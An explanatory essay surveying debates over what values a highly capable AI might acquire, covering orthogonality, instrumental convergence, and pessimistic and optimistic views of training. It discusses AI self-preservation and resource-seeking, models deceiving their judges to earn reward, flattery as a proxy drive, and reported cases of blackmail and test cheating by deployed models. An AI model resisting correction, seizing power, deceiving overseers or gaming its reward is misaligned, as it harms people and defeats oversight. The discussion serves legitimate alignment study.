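# What values a highly capable AI might come to hold, and how likely each is

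## What it means for an AI to have one set of values or another

Developers now build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, search the web and buy things online for users with little supervision. Some researchers expect AI to one day outdo humans at almost every kind of thinking. How such an AI used its abilities would depend on what it wanted, or on whatever plays the part of wanting in a machine. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be quite sure of the purpose they have put into it.

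Researchers disagree about which values a highly capable AI would end up with, and more sharply about whether those values would leave any place for humans. Some expect that almost any very powerful AI built with today's methods would wipe people out. Others think a decent outcome is likely.

### Values as what a system steers towards

In this debate, an AI's values are whatever it pursues across many different situations, whether or not those aims are good. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as "systematic preferences", the criteria by which an agent consistently picks some options over others. Cruelty and a love of stamp collecting both count as values under this definition, which does not require an AI to be conscious or to feel anything.

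A single act is poor evidence of an AI's values. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help a user steal from his employer. It might refuse because it avoids harm to people, but training might also have left it with a habit of refusing any request that mentions theft, or it might have worked out that its makers were testing it. These explanations can be told apart only when the situation changes, for example when the user describes the theft in innocent words or the model concludes that nobody is watching. For Gabriel and Ghazavi, calling an AI compassionate therefore describes a standing disposition, meaning what it would do across a whole range of circumstances. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly distinguishes output-level alignment, where behaviour satisfies the evaluators on some set of tasks, from dispositional alignment, where whatever produces the behaviour stays appropriate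 when contexts and incentives change.

A model's stated values may also differ from those its behaviour reflects. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests this by first having a model rate ten basic human values, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, according to whether advice to a particular user should encourage or discourage each one. The model then writes the advice, once directly and once after reasoning in steps, so that researchers can compare the advice with the ratings. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which covers 106 large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and 625 scenarios, defines a model's values as a latent, stable structure of preferences that its judgments reflect across diverse contexts. "Latent" means that researchers can't observe the values directly and have to infer them from behaviour.

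### Final and instrumental goals

Almost everyone who files a tax return does it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about, such as time with their children. Filing is an instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps the agent get something else. Time with their children is, for most parents, a final goal (or final value), something they want for its own sake. The tax return example comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), a short paper by a philosopher then at Oxford that gave this debate much of its vocabulary.

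Instrumental goals change with circumstances. People file tax returns because the tax office requires them, and would stop at once if it no longer did. Similarly, an AI might help people because it cares about them or because helping them gets it something else, and an observer might not see any difference for a long time. That is why the debate is mostly about final goals. But real agents may not fit neatly into the distinction between final and instrumental goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, relies on this distinction throughout but grants that it is open to debate whether humans have final goals at all. A trained AI's goals could be just as hard to classify.

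### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, a very intelligent AI would not necessarily be wise, or even pursue something worthwhile. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any end, which is the main reason to believe the thesis. The thesis also fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom does not rely on Hume. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he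 could still be superb at planning, which is all the thesis concerns. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there were moral facts that moved every fully rational being who grasped them, a machine might plan brilliantly yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

He allows some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

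The thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. It gives no probability to any of them, and it is no guide to which ones people will build. Almost any string of letters could fill a book, after all, and the books in a real library look nothing like a random sample of such strings. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent some chosen goal, including one that respects humans. He did have a view about likelihood. In the same paper he judges that an AI which values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one which values human welfare. But that is a further claim, about engineering, and he made it years before developers started to train large models on huge quantities of human writing. It could be false and the orthogonality thesis still true. (Some critics go after the thesis itself: Heylighen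 holds that it does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge.)

In arguments about risk, the thesis only rules out inferring that an AI will be kind from the fact that it is very intelligent. Predicting an AI's actual goals requires other information, and Bostrom suggests three sources: the skill and intentions of its designers, the human template it was copied from, if there was one, and the reasons that agents with very different goals would share. By a human template he meant a detailed emulation of a human brain, though training on human text is arguably a looser form of copying.

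### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some instrumental goals would help with such a wide range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Money, for example, is useful to both misers and philanthropists.

He lists five instrumental goals. The first is survival. An agent that still exists next year can work on its goal next year, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. The second is keeping its present final goals, because an agent with altered goals will no longer work towards the old ones. Häggström gives the example of an AI that wants to maximise paperclips and starts to wonder whether it should protect ecosystems instead. Paperclips are its only standard for judging the switch, and switching would usually mean fewer of them. An agent might still change its goals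 on purpose to become a partner others can trust. The other three goals are better thinking, better technology and more resources, all of which help with almost anything.

The thesis matters most for agents that are indifferent to humans. An AI whose only goal is to compute digits of pi does not aim to harm anyone, but it could compute more digits if it had more computers, more energy and more matter to build computers from, and fewer if somebody switched it off. Bostrom observes that human beings might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. The AI might cooperate with people only as long as cooperation yields more digits. Limiting the goal may not help much. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, if it has no better use for them.

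Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usefulness of power for many goals does not show that intelligent agents will pursue it, still less that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he writes, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This seems right, but the pure pi calculator has no other values to weigh against gaining power. The objection has force if real AI systems turn out to have several values and some of them concern people. That depends on how AI gets its values, which instrumental convergence does not explain.

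### Three questions, and what it means to leave humans out

People often conflate three questions: which values a highly capable AI could have, which it is likely to have given how developers make AI, and which of those values would leave humans out. The orthogonality thesis concerns which values are possible. Concluding from it that a goal with room for humans is improbable requires some way of assigning probabilities to goals. It is also easy to overlook that an AI's values could differ from ours and still have a place for us. Thorstad gives the example of a system that puts slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. Its values are, strictly speaking, wrong, but they don't threaten anyone's life.

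An AI's values exclude humans, in the sense relevant here, if the outcome it most prefers, among those it could bring about, contains no humans living well. A world with a few people in cages counts as exclusion, but a world where people flourish on one planet while the AI does as it likes with all the others does not. Whether an AI's values exclude humans can depend on its power, because the definition covers only outcomes it could bring about. An AI that relies on human engineers for its electricity has a reason to keep them healthy, but it may lose that reason once robots can run the power stations, even if its final values stay the same.

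Hostile values exclude humans most plainly, because the AI wants people dead or miserable as an end in itself. Indifferent values give human lives no weight in either direction. They lead to exclusion through instrumental convergence, though not necessarily in every case, because people use land and energy that could serve the AI's goal. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* discusses an AI that wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score, which its developers could arrange with very few resources. An AI that wants so little might not need the land and energy that people use, although it might still want to protect its score from them.

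Partly caring values give human welfare some weight alongside other things. Thorstad describes two ways in which an AI with such values could be dangerous. It might treat the disempowerment of humans as much less bad than it is, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss, which he calls rapid swamping. In the second case, the AI could care considerably about human extinction and still accept it. Writers disagree about how much partial care would protect people, partly because some hold that human value is fragile and that extreme optimisation for even slightly wrong values would destroy it. Fully caring values give human lives the weight that people would want them to have after careful thought.

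The values discussed so far are about outcomes, but an agent can also have values about its own actions. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith places most of his hope for safety in values about actions. A person may badly want an inheritance and never consider murdering someone to get it. Likewise, an AI might rank a world without humans first and still refuse to deceive people or seize power. Or it might be what researchers call corrigible, meaning willing to let its makers correct, change or stop it. An AI that prefers a world without humans would therefore not necessarily get rid of them.

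### How developers make a large model

An AI acquires its values through training, rather than having them written in line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a team of over 100 independent experts, describes a model as a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, in which each connection has a strength, called its weight. It describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts these weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Any knowledge or values the model acquires are stored somewhere in the weights.

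In pre-training, the first long stage, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model are mostly text, and train it to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, illustrates what good prediction requires with a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model needs some grasp of what each of them believes and wants. After pre-training, the model can continue text in the manner of a saint or a swindler, with no particular commitment to either.

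Post-training turns this base model into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and developers reward the ones they want and penalise the others, which makes the rewarded kind more common. The reward may be based on human preferences between answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or, in mathematics and programming, on a check of whether the answer is correct.

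The model first learns from an enormous quantity of human writing, so it has concepts such as honesty and harm before anyone rewards it for anything. But an ordinary reward depends on the model's output, which can have more than one cause. A chatbot that refuses to help with a theft gets the same reward whether it cares about the victim or has learned what graders like. Training reinforces whatever produces the rewarded behaviour, and developers cannot easily tell which motive they have strengthened. The balance between these stages of training is also shifting. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

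It is not entirely clear which part of an AI system its values would belong to. Marks and colleagues compare the language model to an author, and the assistant that users talk to, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a character. In their view, post-training mostly refines the character, and it makes more sense to attribute goals to the character than to the author. They leave open whether the underlying model has aims of its own. To predict what a powerful AI would do, we need to know which values govern the behaviour of the whole system, whichever part they belong to.

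### Four views

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nearly all the values AI could acquire by current methods exclude humans. In Carlsmith's summary, training will produce an AI with a tangle of strange drives, and the world it most wants will have basically no value to people. A more hopeful view is that training on human data makes human-compatible values likely, because a model that learns to think in human concepts will probably end up with motives built out of them. Others hold that values converge as intelligence increases. The philosophers Müller and Cannon, to whom Häggström responds, suggest that an AI able to reason about ethics better than any human would see what is wrong with turning everyone into paperclips. A fourth approach is to list candidate values, such as obedience to the developers' instructions, a desire for reward,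 or a desire for power that began as a means to something else, and weigh each by how strongly training selects for it. People who use this method can reach gloomy or hopeful conclusions, depending on which values they list.

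## The view that almost all possible values leave humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the makers of a highly capable AI to intend decent goals for it, but they expect the AI to end up with different goals that people would find strange and pointless. They think human extinction would be a side effect of the AI pursuing those goals, not a result of it hating people. *IABIED Book Review*, a review of their book, quotes their claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

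They spread the argument over many essays and parables, but it comes down to something like this:

1. Many different sets of drives would lead an AI to do well in training.
2. Most of those sets do not include caring about people.
3. People living well are rarely the cheapest way to satisfy a goal that has nothing to do with people.
4. So an AI able to reshape the world would usually do so without them.

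The conclusion also depends on the AI being powerful enough to get its way and persistent enough to try. To argue that it would be persistent, MIRI points to Stockfish, a chess program that wins without anything like human desires. If an opponent blocks its plan, it finds another route to checkmate. MIRI's researchers think an AI that can finish long projects would similarly have to keep pursuing its goals as events repeatedly disrupt its plans.

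### How varied minds could be

In his early essays, Yudkowsky argued that people badly underestimate how different from us a mind could be. The philosopher Aaron Sloman had already written about the space of possible minds in a 1984 paper. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) starts from Sloman's paper, treats every mind as a piece of software, and argues that there are infinitely many minds.

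Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) argues that AI designs could differ from one another far more than human minds do. Humans all share one brain architecture, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much from each other. AI designs have no similar constraint, and two of them might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. On his map of possible minds, all human minds fit into a tiny dot. When people ask him what AIs will do, he calls it a trick question, because "AI" covers too wide a range of designs to be informative.

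He considers only minds whose complete design fits into a trillion bits, which allows about 2 to the power of a trillion designs. Each design is another chance for the claim that all these minds do some particular thing to be false, and for the claim that at least one does it to be true. He therefore warns against saying that all minds do something or that none do.

Like the orthogonality thesis, this is a point about what is possible, and it doesn't support a claim about most minds. By the same reasoning, a great many possible designs would surely be very good to us.

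MIRI's *The Problem* states that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, and that most states of the world it could try to produce would be incompatible with human life. It compares treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely because we don't know an AI's goals to thinking you have a 50% chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose. That reasoning is a fallacy, but we know the odds in a lottery because we know how the draw works, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AI comes by its goals. There is also a dispute about whether possible goals can be counted at all. Yudkowsky and Soares need some account of what training does to get from a claim about most possible goals to a forecast of the goals an AI will have.

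### Drives that match the target only for a while

A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to. The urge got its ancestors through the winter, but the squirrel doesn't need to know this, and may not know that food will run short. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why natural selection didn't produce a squirrel that wanted to spread its genes and stored nuts as part of a plan to do so. Such a squirrel would need concepts of winter, eating and mating, and a brain that could connect them. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them could have had such a brain, and an instinct was much easier for evolution to produce.

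Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly makes small changes to a model's weights in whichever direction improves its score. It tends to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily produces better behaviour right now, which could be a crude drive that matches the developers' aim only in the kinds of situation found in training. They call such a drive a proxy. The human taste for sugar is a proxy for nutrition, and it served our ancestors well because the sweet things they could find were mostly good for them. Once people had the technology to make junk food, the tastiest foods were often among the least healthy. On this account, more intelligence makes the problem worse, because it gives an agent new ways to satisfy the proxy without serving the aim it used to match.

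Yudkowsky and Soares give flattery as an example from current AI. Training often reinforced answers that flattered the user. A model that wanted to improve users' lives would praise them when praise was likely to help, but they think models instead acquired something closer to a basic impulse to flatter. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary conversation. The difference becomes clear when a model keeps telling a user at risk of psychosis that his ideas are brilliant.

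An AI whose every action served a long-term plan could still have learned the wrong goal. Training on users' ratings, for example, could teach a model to help people or to get people to say it has helped them. No amount of this data would distinguish the two goals unless it included cases in which the user was wrong about what had helped.

Flattery is decent evidence for the first premise, that quite different drives can produce the same good behaviour in training. It is weaker evidence for the second, because a model that flatters people is at least oriented towards people, and flattery is a very human failing. The *IABIED Book Review* reports a similar complaint from the essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which argues that the supposedly alien behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares point to in current models fits human drives better than alien ones.

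The book's answer is a story about a chatbot called Mink, which a company trains to delight its users so that they keep paying. Human taste buds evolved in a world without sucralose, the calorie-free sweetener, so nothing in our evolution prevented us from liking it. Likewise, Mink's training never included whatever might replace a delighted user in the way that sucralose replaces sugar, so nothing in its training prevented Mink from liking that. Once Mink is powerful enough to arrange the world as it likes, the conversations it finds most satisfying might be strings of nonsense, exchanged with puppets that it has put in the place of humans. The story explains how an AI trained to please people could develop a drive that it satisfies best without them. Because the case is invented, it isn't evidence of how often real drives would develop like this. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody could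 predict the details in advance, any more than an observer of early hominids could have predicted ice cream.

### Why they regard human kindness as an accident

Evolution wasn't directed at kindness either, yet it produced humans, many of whom care about strangers and even animals. Perhaps gradient descent could produce such care by accident too. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with an account of where kindness came from in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement.

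Our ancestors lived in groups full of alliances and betrayals, so they benefited from predicting what others would do. Brains are very hard to predict, but each hominid had a brain that worked in much the same way as the others'. It could pretend to have another's beliefs and wants, and see what it would think in that position. The pretence was never completely separate from the hominid's own feelings. We still wince when somebody else drops a rock on their toe, because imagining their pain involves feeling a little of our own. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that sympathy grew out of this overlap. Friendship, romantic love and love of family then blurred together into a general goodwill, at a time when human brains could not yet handle these relationships by explicit reasoning.

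Gradient descent has no such shortcut, they argue, because a language model does not start with a human-like brain to use as a template. It has no toes and no nervous system that signals pain, so it has to learn from scratch to predict creatures quite unlike itself. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* adds that the most effective way for a model to predict an angry person would not involve first becoming angry itself. If so, a model could become extremely good at predicting what hurts people without having anything like an empathic reaction to their pain.

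*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that an intelligent mind could do without human drives, even one as useful as curiosity. A person who hears a strange squawking in the bathroom goes to look because she wants to know what it is. A different kind of mind could notice that odd noises have often turned out to matter, estimate how useful the information would be, and investigate for that reason, without any delight in discovery. It would do the same job by another method, much as a robot arm lifts things without blood or skin. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an AI with 200 wants unlike any human's, such as a peculiar kind of symmetry or computer code that uses memory elegantly. It adds up how well each plan would serve all 200 and picks the plan with the highest total. Nobody could persuade this AI to adopt happiness by telling it how pleasant happiness is, because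 any resources it used on being happy would be lost to the 200 things it already wants. They don't predict that the first superintelligence will work like this, and offer the example only to show that a mind could work differently from a human one.

They think culture makes human values even more accidental. In their view, the belief that all people are equal before the Christian God played a real part in ending most slavery, and they doubt that humanity would have reached the same moral views whatever course its culture had taken. They also don't think developers could simply raise an AI like a child, because culture affected us through the particular brains we have.

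Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to aliens. A species that was better at mathematics before it began to live in large groups might have evolved exact instincts about kinship, with a set level of concern for a sibling and a lower one for a cousin, and never developed a warmth that could extend beyond family to anyone else. They write that they would be saddened, but not shocked, if only 1% of the alien species we met cared about non-aliens like us. They think an AI is much less likely to care about us, because aliens would at least have evolved among other minds and argued about morals, whereas the AI would have grown by solving artificial problems and predicting human text.

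The 1% is an intuition, not a calculation, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their story about empathy is oversimplified. If the story is roughly true, it is a strong reason to doubt that kindness comes automatically with intelligence, but a weaker reason to think kindness improbable in a trained model. The argument about curiosity can also support the opposite conclusion, because if a mind can investigate the world without feeling curious, then presumably it could also care what happens to people without feeling their pain. The comparison with aliens somewhat understates the chance that an AI would care about humans. Aliens would have to extend their concern to a species that had no part in their evolution, while an AI learns from human writing and is then rewarded for how it treats human users. It could value humans in particular without caring about every sentient being.

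In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human concepts might get mixed into an AI's drives, but they deny that a jumble of such concepts would make a good set of drives for a superintelligence. They may be right, but their reply makes the second premise depend on how well training turns human concepts into motives, and the history of hominid empathy is not much help in judging that.

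### Why an indifferent AI would not keep people

Some people hope an AI would keep us around for the sake of something else it values. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought an AI that valued simple explanations would love humans because we are so good at finding them. They also mention Elon Musk's company xAI, which planned to make its AI care about truth and curiosity. They test this kind of hope with the example of an AI that values symmetry, because "symmetry" sounds less noble than "truth".

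An AI that loved symmetry would have little reason to spare us for our fairly symmetrical bodies or the many wheels we make, because it could rearrange the atoms in us and our cities into far more symmetrical things. Even if its idea of symmetry ranked human beings very highly, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive than to keep the rest of us. And if it did keep the rest of us, it would have no reason to let us move about freely when it could store us using fewer resources. Factory farmers kept chickens because nobody had a better way of making eggs, but they kept them in terrible conditions and bred them to lay faster. Any pressure to treat the chickens better comes from people who care at least a little about them.

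MIRI argues in *The Problem* that trade would not protect humans if an AI could gain more by taking over their resources. Under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything, but they may gain more by taking what the other has. When cars replaced horses, people didn't keep trading with the horses. They turned many of the surplus horses into glue, and the survival of the rest depended on how much people liked having them around. An AI might also see humans as rivals, because people who built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. Or it might kill us as a side effect, if its factories multiplied so quickly that their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

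The third premise is the best-supported part of the argument. If an AI has no concern for people, has a goal that more resources would always help it achieve, and has the power to take those resources, it is hard to see why its plans would include a good life for humans. But the premise covers only goals that have nothing to do with people, and it leaves open how many of the goals an AI might actually acquire are like that.

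The first premise is mainly about possibility. It requires only that several sets of drives could produce the same behaviour in training, and there is good evidence that they can. The third is about which means best serve a given end, and doesn't depend on how AI gets its goals. The second may well be true as a statement about the space of possible drives, but read that way it doesn't establish what will happen. To support a figure like 90%, it has to mean that training is likely to produce drives without the right kind of care for people. Yudkowsky and Soares think the right kind is a small target, and that current methods are too crude to hit it.

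### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's 2026 paper criticizes similar arguments by Carlsmith, the philosopher Leonard Dung and others. It does not discuss the book, but much of it also applies to the second premise. Thorstad uses his bank robbery example to show that the usefulness of power is not enough to establish what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

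Thorstad considers what he calls the argument from misalignment, which holds that people will soon deploy many misaligned AIs and that misaligned AIs would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree. He replies that the first claim would be unsurprising if "misaligned" covers any undesirable goal, however minor. But to support the second claim, "misaligned" must mean that an AI's goals are bad enough to make it accept the disempowerment of humanity, which is a much stronger condition. He thinks defenders of the argument have to say more to show that misalignment will go that far.

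Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong. Researchers rewarded one program for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another program learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems, and he expects such errors to become rarer as models grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He also tested an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with this one aim. It refused to infect anybody and explained why that would be wrong.

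However, that is weak evidence about what a model would do with real power. As MIRI points out, an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values.

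## The view that training on human data makes human-compatible values likely

Other researchers are not very worried about the results of the same training methods. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%, which they think is worth considering but doesn't make AI the world's main source of risk. Their main reasons are that developers have far more power over what an AI learns than parents have over what a child learns, and that human values are among the easier things for a model to learn.

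### More control than parents have

Parents who want an honest child have only crude methods. As Belrose (2023) points out in *AI pause will likely backfire*, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, and scientists can't observe most of what happens in it, let alone adjust it. So parents set an example and use rewards and punishments. If they punish a girl for lying, she might become more honest, or she might just get better at hiding it. Belrose finds it striking how well these methods work anyway, since most people adopt the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well.

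Developers, by contrast, can read and change every weight in a model. At each step of gradient descent, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's score on a criterion the developers choose. Nobody can do anything like this with a child's brain. Belrose and Pope add that developers can run many experiments on a model and reset its memory after each one, so it can't adapt to the experimenters.

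Belrose and Pope call models "white boxes" for this reason. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objected that having a model's weights is very different from understanding how it works. He also expects that such understanding would help people build more capable AIs before it helped anyone build safe ones. Pope replied in a comment that by the term he and Belrose meant that gradient descent gives developers more control over a model than rewards and punishments give parents over a child, even if the developers have no idea how the model works.

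Pope seems to be right on this narrower point. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher much more worried than Belrose and Pope, grants in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that nobody could run gradient descent on even a mouse's brain. But he adds that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana".

Developers can't easily see a model's motives, but Belrose thinks gradient descent mostly removes hidden ones. She argues that if an AI were secretly planning to kill you, training would almost surely make it less likely to do so in future, because gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well and a murder plot doesn't improve the model's ratings. Byrnes objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years without their brain erasing it. But he suspects this is because brains adjust desires by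 a cruder method than gradient descent, which would leave her argument about AI mostly intact.

Her argument works best against a hidden aim that plays no part in producing the model's good behaviour. Suppose instead that a model wants something its developers would hate, and behaves well because it knows they would otherwise retrain it. The hidden aim then causes the good behaviour, so weakening it could lower the model's score. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, worries about models that "play the training game", meaning that they do whatever earns the most reward, including misleading the people who judge them. An honest model loses reward whenever the judges are mistaken and a misleading answer would have pleased them more. Cotra argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the game must expect gradient descent to consistently miss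 this way of earning more reward. She would want researchers to predict such misses successfully many times before she relied on them.

Belrose also finds the brain's reward system encouraging. It is simple enough for the genome to encode, yet it reliably gives people empathy for their friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. Developers use reward functions too complicated to fit in a genome, so she thinks they may be better placed than evolution to instil values. She expects training to produce the obvious values, the ones a psychologist watching the model would say it was displaying.

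Byrnes replies that the rewards developers use approximate what human adults prefer rather than copying innate human drives. He guesses that the drive behind laughter involves hormone levels and signals in the hypothalamus, which you couldn't work out from an adult's sense of humour. The drives behind compassion might take hundreds of lines of code to write down, and nobody knows what those lines would be. So the human case shows that a fairly simple reward system can produce kindness, but it is weak evidence that a quite different one will.

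Even excellent control over training would help only if people used it well. Byrnes thinks a catastrophic AI takeover would be likely even if the technical problem had an easy solution, because somebody would build an AI that badly wants some result in the world. That person might want to win a war or make a lot of money, think it wrong to create minds with no aspirations of their own, or be curious to see what happens. This is a reason to doubt the 1% figure, but not a reason to think that developers who try to produce decent values will fail.

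### From human concepts to human values

Control doesn't help much if the right values are very hard to express in a reward. The argument from human data is that developers don't have to express them from scratch, because a model that has learned to predict human writing already has concepts of help, harm and promises, and fine-tuning only has to select among them.

Stories, contracts and family quarrels are full of promises, and what people write next often depends on who promised what. A model that predicts such text well must therefore have some internal pattern that differs between a kept promise and a broken one. This pattern alone doesn't make the model trustworthy, since the model also needs it to write a convincing liar. Fine-tuning has to change the weights so that the pattern affects the model's own choices and the model becomes less likely to carry out a plan that would break a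 promise. This could be a fairly small change, because the pattern already exists.

Pope's comment on the Soares post adds a claim about the order in which models learn things. He thinks human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions, whereas destroying civilisation singlehandedly is very hard, so as models become more capable, they should acquire decent values well before they become that dangerous. Soares had read the essay as confusing an AI that can work out what humans want, which he thinks is obviously coming, with an AI that cares. Pope denied this, and his claim is indeed about caring. But his argument requires training to connect the right concept to the model's decisions, and training could connect a wrong one in several ways.

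One objection to this view is that training can't easily separate concepts that lead to the same answers, such as keeping a promise and doing whatever a grader will approve of. Human writing is full of people trying to please their bosses, so the model will know about pleasing graders too. Soares writes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that he expects an AI to care about proxies for its intended goals "in weird and specific ways". Training on human data gives some reason to think these proxies will be less weird because they will be familiar human ones, but those could include flattery and ambition.

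Training can also fit an AI's motives to the reward too closely. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines an AI that is rewarded partly based on human feedback and kidnaps people's families to force them to give positive feedback. Such an AI would have learned to pursue exactly what its reward measured, even where that measure was wrong.

And a concept can fit every case in training and still go wrong elsewhere, as in the story of Mink and its puppets.

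Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats such failures as parts of one problem. Developers may misjudge the behaviour they are scoring, and they can't collect data on some of the situations that matter most, such as a real opportunity to seize power. The AI may be working against them, and they can't easily see how it thinks. Carlsmith still thinks serious efforts to study and shape AI behaviour could be very powerful, especially if AIs do much of the work.

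Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the alarming things models have already done look more human than alien. Their examples include blackmail by Anthropic's Claude, cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", though they stress that such behaviour is rare. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, so they should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

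Proponents of this view have a point that "alien" may be the wrong word for AIs trained on human data. But whether morally similar AIs would be safe depends a good deal on which humans they resemble, and on what those humans would do if nobody could stop them. Human-like drives are a better starting point than an alien one, such as a passion for symmetry, but they include a desire for power.

Barnett and colleagues also compare training to upbringing. If you raise someone in a culture where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, you can be fairly sure they will grow up to think so too. In this case, people do get what they train for. One possible objection comes from Byrnes's view that children absorb their culture largely because evolution gave them a drive to fit in and imitate role models, which an AI might lack. But Byrnes also observes that a language model doesn't need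 such a drive. A model fresh from pre-training produces human-like text because that is how it works, whereas people imitate others because they want to.

### The actress and her role

Yudkowsky doubts that learning to imitate people does much to give a language model their values. He compares the model to an actress, who can play a devoted nurse convincingly without becoming devoted to nursing. The better she acts, the less her performance reveals about what she wants for herself. Similarly, a model can predict what kind people say without wanting what they want.

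The comparison is useful against anyone who treats a chatbot's warm words as proof of warm feelings, but it is a weaker argument that something else lies behind the words. We know an actress has a life offstage because she is human, and nobody has shown that a language model has an equivalent. Byrnes notes that before any reinforcement learning, there is no clear difference between a model expecting the next word to be "a" and wanting it to be "a". If so, the model at that stage may have no wants of its own for the role to conceal, and training the character could be the main source of any aims the system has. Marks and colleagues also leave this possibility open when they compare the model to an author.

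In a related example, Soares imagines developers training an AI to think like the mathematician John von Neumann, using a record of his thoughts in many situations. The AI might use von Neumann's way of thinking to notice that it isn't human, that it runs much faster than a brain, and that strange beings are trying to use it for their own purposes. Before helping them, it might decide to find out what its own motivations are. Soares thinks von Neumann's patterns of thought would and should lead a mind that didn't share his motives to reason this way.

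The example assumes that training would copy a person's thinking but not their motives. If the AI examined its own motives and found something like von Neumann's concern for other people, doing so would cause no harm. Still, Soares is right that imitating someone's reasoning doesn't guarantee reaching their conclusions, particularly on a question they never faced, such as whether to stay loyal to another species.

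The influence of human data on an AI's values may also depend on how much of the training uses it. Byrnes thinks most of a current model's inclinations come from pre-training, and that later stages only refine them. He expects the most powerful future AIs to work differently, learning continually by reinforcement and changing their own weights as they think. He finds many of Belrose and Pope's hopeful claims plausible for AIs built like today's language models, but thinks they don't apply to the kind he expects. Belrose has replied that their arguments don't require anything like a language model, as long as developers use some kind of white-box optimisation.

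That reply may work for the argument about control but not for the argument from human data, which gets weaker as developers train AIs less to imitate people and more to get results. Soares similarly argues that human feedback does less to tie an AI's motives to people's once they judge the outcome of a long plan instead of each sentence.

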